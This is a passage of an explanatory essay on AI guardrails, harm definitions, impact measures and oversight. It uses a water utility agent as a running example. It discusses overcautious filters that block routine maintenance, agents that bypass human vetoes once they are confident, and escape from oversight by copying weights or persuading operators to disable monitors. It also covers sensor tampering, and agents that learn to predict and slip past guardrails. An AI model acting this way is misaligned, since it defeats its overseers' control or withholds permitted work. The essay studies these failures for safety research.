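In an earlier essay, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024), Bengio advises against getting such data by asking people to label examples of harm, because a model could easily overfit them. He would instead have the AI consider every interpretation of harm that is plausible given all of human culture in its data. People might first clarify in plain language which kinds of harm they care about, through a democratic process or a document such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

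Texts are good evidence of how people use a word. For example, what people write about water bills is evidence against a reading of "harm" on which every water bill is a serious harm. But texts may be consistent with several readings. Philosophers who disagree about whether a withheld benefit is a harm mostly agree on the facts of their examples, so more of their writing would only give the model more evidence that they disagree. Bengio and colleagues accept this limit in the 2026 paper. They say that Scientist AI, like human scientists, is not guaranteed to converge to the moral truth, and that their argument for its accuracy covers only claims that are definitely true or false.

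Data also can't separate two readings that predict the same records, just as correct labels couldn't separate the translator from the simulator. Bengio and colleagues give the example of harm that has occurred and harm that someone has recorded, which are the same while the recording system works. With a small enough κ, both readings are likely to stay in the set, so the guardrail can block a first attempt to tamper with the records, provided that the right reading counts tampering as harmful. If an attempt succeeds, the records will favour the wrong reading. For example, if the right reading gave a 90% chance that a harm report would appear and the wrong one gave 1%, the absence of a report would shift the odds about tenfold toward the wrong reading.

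So more data may never remove caution about what harm means, although it usually removes caution about facts. If nothing in the data counts against the distress reading, a filter that uses the worst reading will block the flushing plan every year. The company can end this by telling the model that a few hours of brown water don't count as harm. That statement is evidence about what the designers meant, and it takes almost no effort to collect. But it is also the kind of value judgement the company hoped to avoid by holding several readings. Holding them still helps, because the company needs to make such judgements only when a plan depends on them.

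### When no reading covers the harm

Every bound in the guardrail paper requires the true theory to have some prior weight. Suppose flushing the mains also sends chlorinated water into a stream and ruins a fish farm outside the city. All three readings are about residents, so this loss isn't harm under any of them. Lowering the cut-off doesn't help, because the highest of the three harm estimates is zero.

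A model without the right theory can also become confident in a wrong one. In an example from the paper, a coin is fair, but the model considers only two theories, that it favours heads or that it favours tails by the same amount. Suppose the chance of heads is 60% under one theory and 40% under the other. Once there have been ten more heads than tails, the model's odds are 58 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If tails later lead by ten, the odds become 58 to 1 that it favours tails. With enough tosses, the model will repeatedly reach any given level of confidence in each theory.

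Bengio considers missing hypotheses the most serious kind of error. A network that leaves out a hypothesis may be confidently wrong about harm, while wrongly including one makes the guardrail more cautious than necessary. Sampling from the network won't reveal the omission, because the network almost never produces the missing hypothesis.

He proposes searching more widely for hypotheses and making sure the AI considers all the theories people have written down. These theories would also get a higher prior, because the prior favours short descriptions and the AI could describe a published theory by citing it. The AI would then miss only theories that people have missed too. That should cover the fish farm, since people have written a great deal about polluted streams, but it may not cover harms from technology so new that nobody has described them.

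### How much useful action survives

Including more readings of harm makes a filter less likely to miss one that matters, but more of them will flag harmless plans. Suppose each reading flags as harmful 5% of the plans that people would welcome, independently of the other readings. A filter that blocks every flagged plan passes 86% of these good plans with three readings, 36% with 20, and 0.6% with 100. Real readings overlap, so the losses would be smaller. If the filter instead averages over 100 equally weighted readings, with a 3% limit, and each flag means certain harm, it passes about 26% of the good plans. But it also passes any harmful plan that only three of the 100 readings flag.

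In *Bengio's Alignment Proposal*, a 2024 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter expected the interpretation that "there is harm whenever a person wouldn't understand what is going on" to cause paralysis. The commenter guessed that its weight would not be very low, and it would block every plan too complicated for people to follow. Those include many of the plans people would want a very capable agent for.

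A defender replied that access to the whole posterior would let designers choose how much weight a reading needs before the filter acts on it, and vary this with the context. The sceptic answered that designers can already adjust the threshold of an ordinary classifier. They can also train a handful of models separately and compare their answers, which is roughly like drawing a few samples from the posterior. Such an ensemble gives little information about readings with a weight far below one over the number of models. The sceptic doubted that this matters, because the reading about human confusion would already be causing false alarms at weights that low.

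Some caution is tolerable. Another commenter said that an AI too indecisive to take charge of a burning aeroplane could still do important work, such as inventing technology or designing safer successors. The greater worry was that if an AI did nothing useful, its programmers would probably turn the caution down until it did something. For the water company, that means raising the cut-off from a hundredth to a tenth of the top weight. The agent can then flush the mains, but the filter now ignores every reading below the new cut-off, including any that is right about some other plan.

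Bengio is less troubled by indecision. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin asked him whether the predictor might answer "I don't know" all the time in fields with few verified facts. Bengio said it might give probabilities far from 0 and 1 in such fields, and he wants this kind of humility on serious safety questions. That is harder to accept when H is "harm to residents" and the filter stops routine maintenance than when H is something like mass death, because most readings of "mass death" agree about ordinary plans.

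The guardrail paper lists overcaution as its first open problem. Some simple theories may fit even an arbitrarily large dataset and still predict harm from harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent. For example, the company's engineers could show that they flush the mains every spring and nobody considers it harmful. This helps with plans that people already carry out, but not with plans that only the agent could have devised, because nobody can demonstrate those.

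### Is this already value learning?

*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes one form of value learning in which an agent keeps a probability distribution over values and updates it when new information arrives. A filter that does this with interpretations of "harm" is learning about values in the same way. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion who had worked at Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI said researchers there had already explored the approach. The commenter thought finding a set of definitions that covers the real harms and still lets the AI act might not be much easier than learning a single definition.

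The critics are therefore right that the filter has to learn about values, but it has less to learn than an aligned agent. Each interpretation only has to sort outcomes into harmful and harmless, not rank them. The correct interpretation only has to be probable enough to stay in the set, whereas an agent that pursues the most probable interpretation needs that one to be correct. A predictor can also estimate what people mean by "harm" without adopting any goal, while Armstrong's agent adopts the values it selects.

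*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others, models a robot that is meant to do what a person values but is itself unsure what that is. The robot can act at once and bypass human oversight, do nothing, or let the person decide.

Suppose the water agent thinks there is a 70% chance that flushing the mains is worth +4 to residents and a 30% chance that it is worth −6. Flushing without asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the engineer on duty knows what residents want and vetoes the plan when it is bad, asking the engineer first has an expected value of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. The agent does best by asking, so it has a reason to leave the engineer in control.

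That reason weakens as the agent learns. Once it is 99% sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 3.90 and asking is worth 3.96. If the engineer also vetoes 5% of good plans by mistake, asking is worth 3.76, so the agent does better by acting without permission.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into a general objection. One argument for an uncertain AI to accept shutdown is that people know something about its ideal goal that it doesn't. But the AI may prefer to learn what they know by observing them, and it then has no further reason to defer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as the response of Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to Russell's group.

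One reply is that an agent that has really learned what people want would serve them better by ignoring a mistaken veto. On this view, the danger is an agent that becomes certain of the wrong values because it gave the right ones no weight at the start, the same gap that undermines the Bayesian guardrail. But designers can't easily tell the two agents apart, since both are confident and resist correction.

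Whether an AI defers to a human also depends on what each of them knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) reports that an AI has no incentive to defer when it knows everything the human knows, and always has one when the human knows everything the AI knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information or the AI less can make the AI defer less.

Researchers have started to build larger systems on the same principle. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes Assistance Zero, which helps a person in the video game Minecraft when there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The paper's own approach is closer to a guardrail, because it studies when to call on human oversight and doesn't try to infer what people want.

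A guardrail can also become less cautious about what harm means as interpretations lose weight and drop out of the set. But it doesn't depend on the agent's willingness to ask, so it checks the agent's plans whether the agent is confident or uncertain. Its limit on risk also still applies when only one interpretation remains. For example, a filter left with a single interpretation of "contamination" will still block a plan that has a 10% chance of causing it.

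## Forbidding specific events or large effects instead of harm in general

A guardrail needs several interpretations of "harm" only if its rules use the word. Designers could instead forbid a short list of specific events, such as the agent copying itself to an outside computer, or limit how much the agent changes the world, whether or not the changes are harmful. Someone still has to choose the events for a list, a choice that supporters of a limit on change hope to avoid.

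### Events that engineers can name

In the 2024 Alignment Forum exchange about latent variables, the defender of guaranteed safe AI named some properties that designers might prove with a fairly simple world model, such as that the AI will never copy itself to an external computer, communicate outside a trusted channel or tamper with a particular sensor. None of these properties depends on a definition of harm, so the water company could adopt them all without asking residents what they value.

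The defender compared this with ordinary engineering. Cryptographers can prove that a protocol is unbreakable, given some assumptions, without predicting what its users will do. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the Earth's climate. Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, also use bridges as a model in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Ammann says that about a quarter of the bridges from the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that engineers can now state a tiny, precise risk for a given load. Goldhaber wants similar figures for an AI in one specific area, such as power infrastructure. The host finds this clear for self-driving cars but considers specifications for general-purpose systems an open research problem.

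These proofs work because they hold no matter what the unmodelled part of the world does. The protocol is secure against every attacker its assumptions allow, so nobody has to predict which attacker will appear. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way. The world model can list a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what a person will do, and the verifier checks the specification against each of them.

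For example, the water company could connect its agent to the outside world only through a link that carries one 100-byte valve command per second. If the agent's weights (the numbers that make up its neural network) fill 100 gigabytes, sending out a copy would take about 32 years. The engineers can show this without modeling customers, contractors or hackers, as long as the link is the only way out. They need to check that assumption separately, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the underlying hardware.

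The defender's most ambitious example was a model of the human body that could show whether a chemical is safe to swallow. Nobody had such a model, but the defender thought AI tools might help build one fairly soon. However, developers who used it to check an AI's proposed drugs would start to need a general definition of harm again. Many chemotherapy drugs are poisonous and doctors prescribe them anyway, so a filter that blocked every poison would block them too. A ban on drugs that stop the heart would be easier to apply, but it would miss drugs that damage the liver.

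### Can a narrow question need a broad model?

The sceptic in the exchange doubted that a narrow model is enough to answer a narrow question, because almost anything can help cause a forbidden event. The sceptic compared this to predicting only scientific papers written in lower case, which is just as hard as predicting text in general, even though it sounds like a smaller task.

Suppose the water agent is about to email a maintenance program to a contractor. This could put a copy of the agent on the contractor's laptop, depending on what the program does and whether the contractor runs it. The slow link rules out all email, so nobody has to predict the outcome. But with such a conservative filter, the company loses every useful email the agent might have sent.

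The sceptic accepted that people should check an AI's output with existing tools wherever those tools are good enough. The open question was whether any interesting cases are too hard for existing tools but within reach of a model less capable than the agent. The sceptic thought an interpretable model as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would be useless for such cases. The defender agreed about GPT-3, saying that its abilities are broad and shallow, while safety proofs usually need narrow and deep ones.

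The defender illustrated this with chess. Suppose developers want to be sure that nobody can beat their chess program in *n* moves or fewer. They could hire people to play against it, but the players might miss a winning line. The developers could instead train a model of the rules, estimate how often it is wrong, and use it to prove that no line of play wins that quickly. The rules are much simpler than good play, so the model can be far less capable than the program it checks. If a real game contradicted the model, the operators could stop the program.

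Water networks resemble chess in this respect, since the physics of pipes is simpler than running a utility well. But small errors in the model can still undermine a guarantee that covers many steps, just as small risks add up over many actions. If a model has a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a formula from Dalrymple and colleagues guarantees only a 37% chance that a policy the model rates as safe will stay safe for 1,000 steps.

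### Two forbidden events, word by word

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues give escape from human oversight as one sample harm event. They define it as the system having taken actions that "meaningfully reduce" people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. Their examples are copying its weights to an external server, setting up lasting communication channels outside the audited infrastructure, and persuading operators to disable monitoring.

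Engineers can define the copying fairly exactly, but "meaningfully reduce" is harder to define. If the water agent rewrites its control software to waste less water, but the new code takes engineers twice as long to read, the agent has reduced their ability to inspect it. If the agent runs the network so well for ten years that nobody remembers how to operate the valves by hand, the company can no longer shut it down safely, although no single action looked like an escape. Somebody has to make a value judgement about how much loss of control is acceptable in return for better service.

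"Persuading" has a similar problem, because an agent might honestly report that a monitor is faulty and should be off for an hour. The worst-case method also fails here, since some operator might respond to almost any message by disabling the monitor. A verifier that accounts for every possible reaction would therefore have to block almost every message to the operators, and one that accounts only for likely reactions needs a model of how people behave.

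Their other event is a concentration of economic, computational or political resources in a single actor "beyond a specified threshold", whether that actor is the AI or somebody else. To specify the threshold, the designers have to choose what to measure as well as the number. Computing power has units, and market share can be measured once somebody has defined the market, but political influence has no obvious unit.

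The threshold also depends on which concentrations people consider legitimate. The water company already supplies every tap in the city, so it would violate a ban on any company controlling more than half of the supply from the first day. If the designers exempt utilities, an agent can accumulate resources through a utility. The designers must also decide what counts as a "single actor", since two firms with the same owner could each stay just below the limit.

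Bengio and colleagues point out that many outputs that each seem plausible could together produce such a concentration of power. A filter would therefore have to add up small contributions over months, and it might block an ordinary contract because earlier contributions had almost reached the limit. Even so, the company has much less to decide than if it had to define harm. It needs a measure, a limit and some exemptions, but it doesn't have to compare concentrated power with brown water or a noisy pump.

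### The nearest route that isn't on the list

A list of forbidden events leaves the agent's goal unchanged, so an agent that can't use one method will tend to use the closest one the list allows. Suppose the water agent earns a bonus for high pressure readings, and the company forbids it to alter pressure sensor 12. The agent could warm the pipe beside the sensor, change the software that converts the signal into a pressure, or raise the pressure only when the sensor takes a reading.

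The company could add these tricks to the list as it discovers them. But according to *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017), designers who start by telling an AI not to kill anyone will then need to forbid it from imprisoning people or taking away their happiness or free will, and they will need more such rules as the AI becomes more powerful.

Forbidding a broader event blocks more routes. The company could forbid any plan that makes the reading from sensor 12 differ from the true pressure by more than 5%. This rule would cover the warm pipe and the altered software, though not the well-timed bursts of pressure. But the filter now needs the true pressure, which brings back the ELK problem. Designers often face this trade-off, because a rule about a result is harder to evade than a rule about a specific act, but it is also harder to check and needs a better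 model.

A short list of forbidden events works best where there is a physical bottleneck. If every copy of the agent has to pass through one slow link, a rule about that link covers every way of copying, including ways nobody has thought of. Many harms have no such bottleneck.

### Grades of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a scale that runs from no specification to a complete account of what humans want. A short list of prohibitions occupies only a small part of that scale. The examples here apply each level to the water company.

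| Level | Kind of specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The agent runs the network unchecked |
| 1 | The intuitions of human judges | Engineers approve plans that seem safe |
| 2 | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | "Don't harm residents" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Pressure at the hospital stays above 2 bar |
| 4 | Formal logic that relies on neural networks to recognise some human concepts | No home receives "brown water", which a trained network identifies |
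| 5 | Rules that an AI composes from parts that people have audited | A long rulebook for the whole network, built from checked definitions |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A full formal definition of harm to residents |
| 7 | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts | Everything residents want from their city |

The levels rank specifications by how much safety they would provide if implemented successfully, not by how many harms they cover. The level 2 rule covers far more harms than the level 3 rule, but nobody can prove how the black-box AI will interpret it.

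Most lists of forbidden events belong at level 3, and Dalrymple and colleagues think several would already be useful. Their examples include computers that provably keep out anyone without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in one place or for a limited time. They also note that a rule for a whole system can be easier to write than rules for its parts. For example, engineers can specify that a self-driving car must not hit anything even if they can't formally define what its camera software should recognise as a pedestrian.

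The same paper also shows how quickly a narrow rule can become broad. In a longer example about DNA synthesis, the specification rejects sequences that could help produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances harmful to health, and accepts those that could benefit people. A list of pathogens would no longer be enough to apply this rule. Botulinum toxin, for example, is both a deadly poison and a common medicine, so the system would have to judge what a customer is likely to do with it.

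### Where the Safeguarded AI programme stands

Dalrymple designed Safeguarded AI for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann explains that this demonstration was also meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verifiable "gatekeepers", guardrails that require proof.

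The programme has since narrowed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI because he now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon anyway. The money for that work, which Ammann puts at £18 million, went instead to software tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA later cancelled a second round of funding for systems that control physical equipment and moved its main applications to cybersecurity.

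According to ARIA's current *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has a budget of £59 million, of which £22 million supports eight cybersecurity projects. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Ammann is now the director and Dalrymple a technical adviser. The programme will end in late 2027.

These projects need fairly narrow specifications. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections over the open internet, including those that water systems use. Engineers can specify which messages a firewall should let through without deciding what is good for the people who drink the water. Ammann lists water and wastewater operations among the possible later applications.

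The change of direction is weak evidence about whether broader specifications are possible, because neither Ammann nor ARIA attributes it to the difficulty of writing them. Ammann says that AI advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. A gatekeeper also offers little protection if people can get an equally capable AI without one, and ARIA says the programme's hope that high-risk AI might not become openly available has proved wrong.

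Dalrymple has become less hopeful about guarantees in general. In January 2026 he said that the science of making AI systems reliable was unlikely to arrive in time given the economic pressure, according to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*. He considered controlling and mitigating the downsides the next best option.

### Limiting the size of the effect

A limit on the agent's total effect would catch harms that nobody thought to list. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe the aim as getting an AI to do its task and "do nothing else", though they call a formal definition of low impact elusive. Armstrong and Levinstein give the AI this utility function:

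U = u − μR

Here u measures success at the task, R measures the AI's impact, and μ sets how heavily that impact is weighted. u has an upper limit so that success at the task can never outweigh a huge impact. For example, if u ranges from 0 to 1 and μ is 100, any plan with R above 0.01 is worse than doing nothing, even if it completes the task perfectly.

To measure R, they compare the world if the AI is switched on, X, with the world if it never is, ¬X. Any action moves some atoms, so R can't count every difference. One of their proposals describes the world with millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V_w is the full list of values that these facts have in a possible world *w*, then

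R = max |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

where the maximum is over all possible worlds. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that an AI can't gain much power without disturbing some of these facts. The facts don't need careful definitions either. The stock exchange's closing numbers could simply be the signal on a particular wire, whatever it means.

Taken literally, however, the formula misses some large changes. Suppose that 100 of the facts behave like tosses of independent fair coins, and the AI raises the chance of heads to 60% for all of them. Any complete list of 100 results is still extremely unlikely, so R stays below 10⁻²². Comparing the facts one at a time would reveal a shift of 0.1 in the probability of each. Armstrong and Levinstein say, though, that softer versions of the maximum could also work.

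### Relative reachability and attainable utility

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure what an action makes impossible. They divide an impact penalty into a baseline state *s′*, which is what the agent's effect is compared with, and a measure *d* of how far the current state *s* has departed from it. The agent then receives

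r − β × d(s; s′)

where *r* is the reward for the task and β is the weight of the penalty.

Their measure uses the reachability of one state from another. In its simplest form, Reach(s, x) is the highest probability with which the agent could ever get from state *s* to state *x*. Relative reachability is the average loss over all the states in the set S:

d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max{Reach(s′, x) − Reach(s, x), 0}

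Suppose the water company's model contains a valve that is open or shut, an aquifer that is fresh or salty, and a wetland that is wet or drained, giving eight possible states. The agent can always reopen the valve. But pumping too hard lets in seawater that makes the aquifer permanently salty, and a drained wetland never recovers. At the start, the aquifer is fresh and the wetland is wet, so all eight states are reachable.

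| Plan | States still reachable | Can the agent return to the baseline? | d_RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut the valve overnight | 8 | Yes | 0 |
| Ruin the aquifer | 4 | No | 0.5 |
| Ruin the aquifer and drain the wetland | 2 | No | 0.75 |

Earlier methods checked only whether the agent could return to the baseline. They gave both destructive plans the maximum penalty, so an agent that had ruined the aquifer had no further reason to spare the wetland. Relative reachability gives the two plans different penalties.

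Attainable utility, a measure by Turner and colleagues that the same paper restates, replaces states with goals. It takes a set G of arbitrary reward functions and compares how well the agent could do on each:

d_AU(s; s′) = (1/|G|) Σ |V_g(s′) − V_g(s)|

V_g(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from state *s* if its goal were *g*. Suppose the three goals in G are a fresh aquifer, a wet wetland and a shut valve, and each gives a reward of 1 when met. Ruining the aquifer reduces the first value from 1 to 0 and doesn't change the other two, so the penalty is 1/3.

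Attainable utility also penalises gains, because its formula uses absolute differences. If the water agent took over the next city's pumps, it could do better on many possible goals, and this would count as impact. Relative reachability would penalise the takeover only if it made some state harder to reach. This makes attainable utility more useful than relative reachability against an agent that seeks power.

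### Known failures

Any impact measure needs a baseline, and the obvious ones create bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop people from making permanent changes. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a robot in a sushi restaurant takes a dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it. The water agent might similarly stop a resident from filling in an old well.

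If the baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted, the agent may undo its own good work, a problem known as offsetting. Suppose a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the robot, so the intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline, and the robot puts it back on the belt. A water agent that saved the aquifer from seawater could have the same reason to let the seawater in afterwards. Offsetting happens only if the measure penalises the rescue. Attainable utility may penalise it, but the simple form of relative reachability doesn't, because a fresh aquifer can still become salty.

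Krakovna and colleagues prefer a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is penalized once for the rescue and gains nothing by reversing it. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the robot puts it on the belt, the method also predicts what would follow if the agent stopped acting. In their tests on small simulated grids, combining this baseline with either relative reachability or attainable utility avoided interference, offsetting and insensitivity to the size of the damage. They describe avoiding these failures as a bare minimum, and other bad incentives may remain.

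One weakness of averaging over states is that each further loss counts for less. If each irreplaceable thing in the model is either intact or lost, every loss halves the number of reachable states, so the first loss counts as 0.5, the second as 0.25 and the fourth as only 0.0625. With a limit of 0.1 per action, a filter would protect the aquifer in an unspoilt region but let an agent ruin it in a region that had already lost three other irreplaceable things.

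Useful changes can also be large. Krakovna and colleagues want an agent that won't break a vase to save time but will break eggs to make an omelette, so they use a penalty instead of a ban. With β at 10 and *d* at 0.5, ruining the aquifer incurs a penalty of 5, so the agent won't do it for a reward of 3. If flooding a valley to build a reservoir has the same *d*, the agent will do it for a reward of 20.

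A guardrail can't use this remedy directly. It could treat "*d* exceeds 0.1" as its harm event, but it would then block the plan for the reservoir as well as the plan that ruins the aquifer. To tell them apart, it would need an estimate of each plan's value, and it can't rely on the untrusted agent for one. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest loopholes for specific large effects that people want, since people often have a clearer idea of the benefit they want than of everything that could go wrong. The company could approve the reservoir by name and keep the limit for everything else.

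### Are impact measures free of values?

These measures are appealing because they seem to need no list of things people care about. Krakovna and colleagues want to avoid having to penalise each possible disruption explicitly, and attainable utility works with arbitrary goals. Armstrong and Levinstein are more guarded. They say people really want "no *important* impact", since it hardly matters if a president's atoms are slightly to the left of where they would have been.

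The way modellers describe the world can affect what counts as important. In the water example, ruining the aquifer and draining the wetland each carry a penalty of 0.5. Suppose the modellers instead record four levels of salt in the aquifer, and the level can only rise. Pumping until the water is as salty as possible now removes three quarters of the states, so its penalty is 0.75, while the penalty for draining the wetland is still 0.5. The aquifer counts for more only because the modellers described it in more detail. If they left the wetland out of the model, the agent could drain it without penalty.

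The set of goals involves a similar choice. Armstrong and Levinstein discuss an alternative form of R that checks whether switching on the AI makes much difference to any of a large set of utility functions. They would want the set to contain roughly everything humans may care about, plus many others in case of gaps. So the measure needs information about human values, but, as with the readings of "harm", the right utility function only has to be somewhere in the set.

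Here too, a limit can use either the worst case or the average. A limit based on the largest change in any of these functions may block a plan that would score badly only on a utility function nobody holds. The attainable utility penalty averages the changes instead. If each goal is worth between 0 and 1 and only one in a thousand concerns the wetland, draining it adds at most 0.001 to the penalty.

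### Which catastrophes a short list could cover

Short lists of forbidden events work best against catastrophes that must pass through a few points engineers can control, and worst against harm that builds up through ordinary, permitted actions.

| Catastrophe | A possible rule | What the rule misses | Useful work it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI spreads beyond its developers' control | The weights never leave one data centre | Harm the AI does from inside the data centre | Running the AI on customers' own machines |
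| An engineered pandemic | DNA synthesisers refuse listed pathogens | New pathogens, and synthesisers without the rule | Some vaccine research |
| A citywide loss of water | No plan takes more than one pumping station offline | Contamination at normal pressure | Some urgent repairs |
| A gradual concentration of power | No actor exceeds a set share of computing power | Alliances, and influence that doesn't need computers | Some large research projects |

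Mass manipulation is missing from the table because it has no obvious bottleneck. Manipulating people and giving them good advice both involve sending messages, and they differ in how the messages affect readers. Banning all unscripted conversation would prevent most manipulation, but it would also make a chatbot useless.

An impact limit could fill some of the gaps in the table. A new pathogen that killed millions would change almost any broad set of facts about the world, so the limit could cover it even if it was not on a list of forbidden events. But the filter would need a world model that could predict the outbreak, and a measure sensitive enough to detect slow manipulation might also count a successful school as a large effect.

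An agent could still do plenty of work under such rules. It could operate valves within fixed pressure limits, prove theorems or translate old software into a safer programming language, since engineers can state most of what must not happen in these tasks. It could also draw up plans for a new reservoir and leave the decision to the city. The rules would be much more restrictive for an agent that negotiates contracts, hires people and answers the public's questions, because most of its effects depend on what other people decide to do.

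## What happens when a capable agent searches for gaps in the filter

Every filter described so far has gaps. A harm event can leave out the fish farm, a list of forbidden events can miss a route, and a world model can underestimate a risk. The damage from a gap depends largely on whether anything is searching for it.

Some guardrail errors are unavoidable. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) treats a guardrail as a machine that decides whether a program may run. Suppose "dangerous" describes what a program does, and some programs are dangerous while others aren't. The paper proves that no such machine can block every dangerous program and allow every harmless one. A finite blacklist always misses some dangerous programs because there are infinitely many. The proof rules out only an exact filter, since a conservative filter can still block every dangerous program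 if it also blocks some harmless ones.

### Errors in goals and errors in filters

The same mistake does more damage in a goal than in a filter. If a goal gives a terrible outcome the highest score, the agent works towards that outcome. A filter that wrongly passes the same outcome does no harm until an agent proposes it.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a small error in a goal can be disastrous. In one example, an agent sets two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach.

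| Setting | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is wrong about only one setting, but it now gives that setting the highest score. Cross and colleagues represent the agent's optimising power as a number, *k*. In one version of their model, the agent starts with an equal chance of choosing each of the four settings, multiplies each chance by e^(*k* × value), then rescales the results to add up to 1. The chance of a crash is 25% when *k* is 0, 70% when *k* is 10, and over 99% when *k* is 50.

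Cross and colleagues prove that if the number of possible outcomes is finite and people consider none of them perfect, a test that tolerates even one wrong value will accept some catastrophic goals. For example, 20 on/off switches have about a million possible settings, and an agent could agree with people about all but one of them and still cause a crash. The proof doesn't show that training is likely to produce such goals. They expect that the most natural goals that pass a strict test will be well aligned.

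Suppose the agent has the right values and the filter wrongly passes the crash. The agent sends both trains straight anyway, so the filter's mistake has no effect. If the agent has the wrong values and the filter is right, the filter blocks the crash, and the agent's next choice is to send both trains straight, which is what people wanted. A crash happens only if the agent and the filter are wrong about the same setting.

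### How search removes the advantage

Suppose the water company's filter misses 1 in 10,000 harmful plans, and 1 in 100 of the agent's plans is harmful. If the agent doesn't choose plans based on how likely they are to pass the filter, one plan in a million will be harmful and get through. At 1,000 plans a day, that is one harmful action every 1,000 days, or a little under three years.

An agent that tries 100,000 harmful plans can expect ten to pass the same filter. The filter's error rate hasn't changed, but the agent now submits many plans, all of them harmful.

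The filter would also block about 99,990 plans, which the operators ought to notice. If they shut the agent down after ten blocked plans, the chance that a harmful one gets through first is about 0.1%. This works well against an agent that has to submit plans to find out which ones pass, but it fails if the agent did its searching earlier, in training. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, might learn to predict which plans the guardrail will block, especially if it has data on past rejections. The operators might then see no blocked plans.

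Testing has the same weakness. To be 95% confident that the filter misses no more than 1 harmful plan in 10,000, the company would have to test it on about 30,000 harmful plans without a miss. The result would apply only to plans from the same source as the test plans. According to *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), statistical calibration can guarantee a limit on the filter's error rate if the filter doesn't influence which plans arrive, though sometimes only by blocking everything. But once blocking changes what the agent proposes next, error rates measured without the filter in place may not predict the error rates with it.

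### What an incomplete objective does to everything else

An agent can also cause harm without looking for errors in the filter, simply by using up whatever its objective leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, with these assumptions:

- People care about L attributes of the world, and more of each is better.
- The agent's objective covers only J of them, where J is less than L, and rises with each one it covers.
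- Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The agent keeps optimising until its score is as high as it can get.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the agent could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise something in its objective, and get a better score.

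The second theorem shows how far this can lower people's utility. It assumes compactness, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under this assumption, people's utility can fall below any given level if the lowest possible value of a missing attribute is low enough.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a small example that shows why the lowest values matter. There are two attributes, *x* and *y*, and people's utility is *x* + *y*. Neither can fall below 0, and resources limit them to

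2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Let *x* be water pressure and *y* be quiet at night. The best state has both at about 3.32, for a total utility of 6.64. An agent that maximises only pressure ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at 0, for a total of 4.25. The city's utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if both started at 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if both started at 2.

So an incomplete objective doesn't always leave people worse off. Neth says of the second case, "The lower bound rescues us." If quiet could fall to −10 instead, the agent would lower it that far to gain another 0.07 of pressure, and the total would be about −5.7.

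Neth also objects that compactness excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, even though incomplete objectives can fail under those functions too. Cross and colleagues show that listing every attribute may not be enough, because the objective can still trade them off wrongly. In their example, a restaurant's agent has an objective that includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but it gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

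### Does the theorem carry over to constraints?

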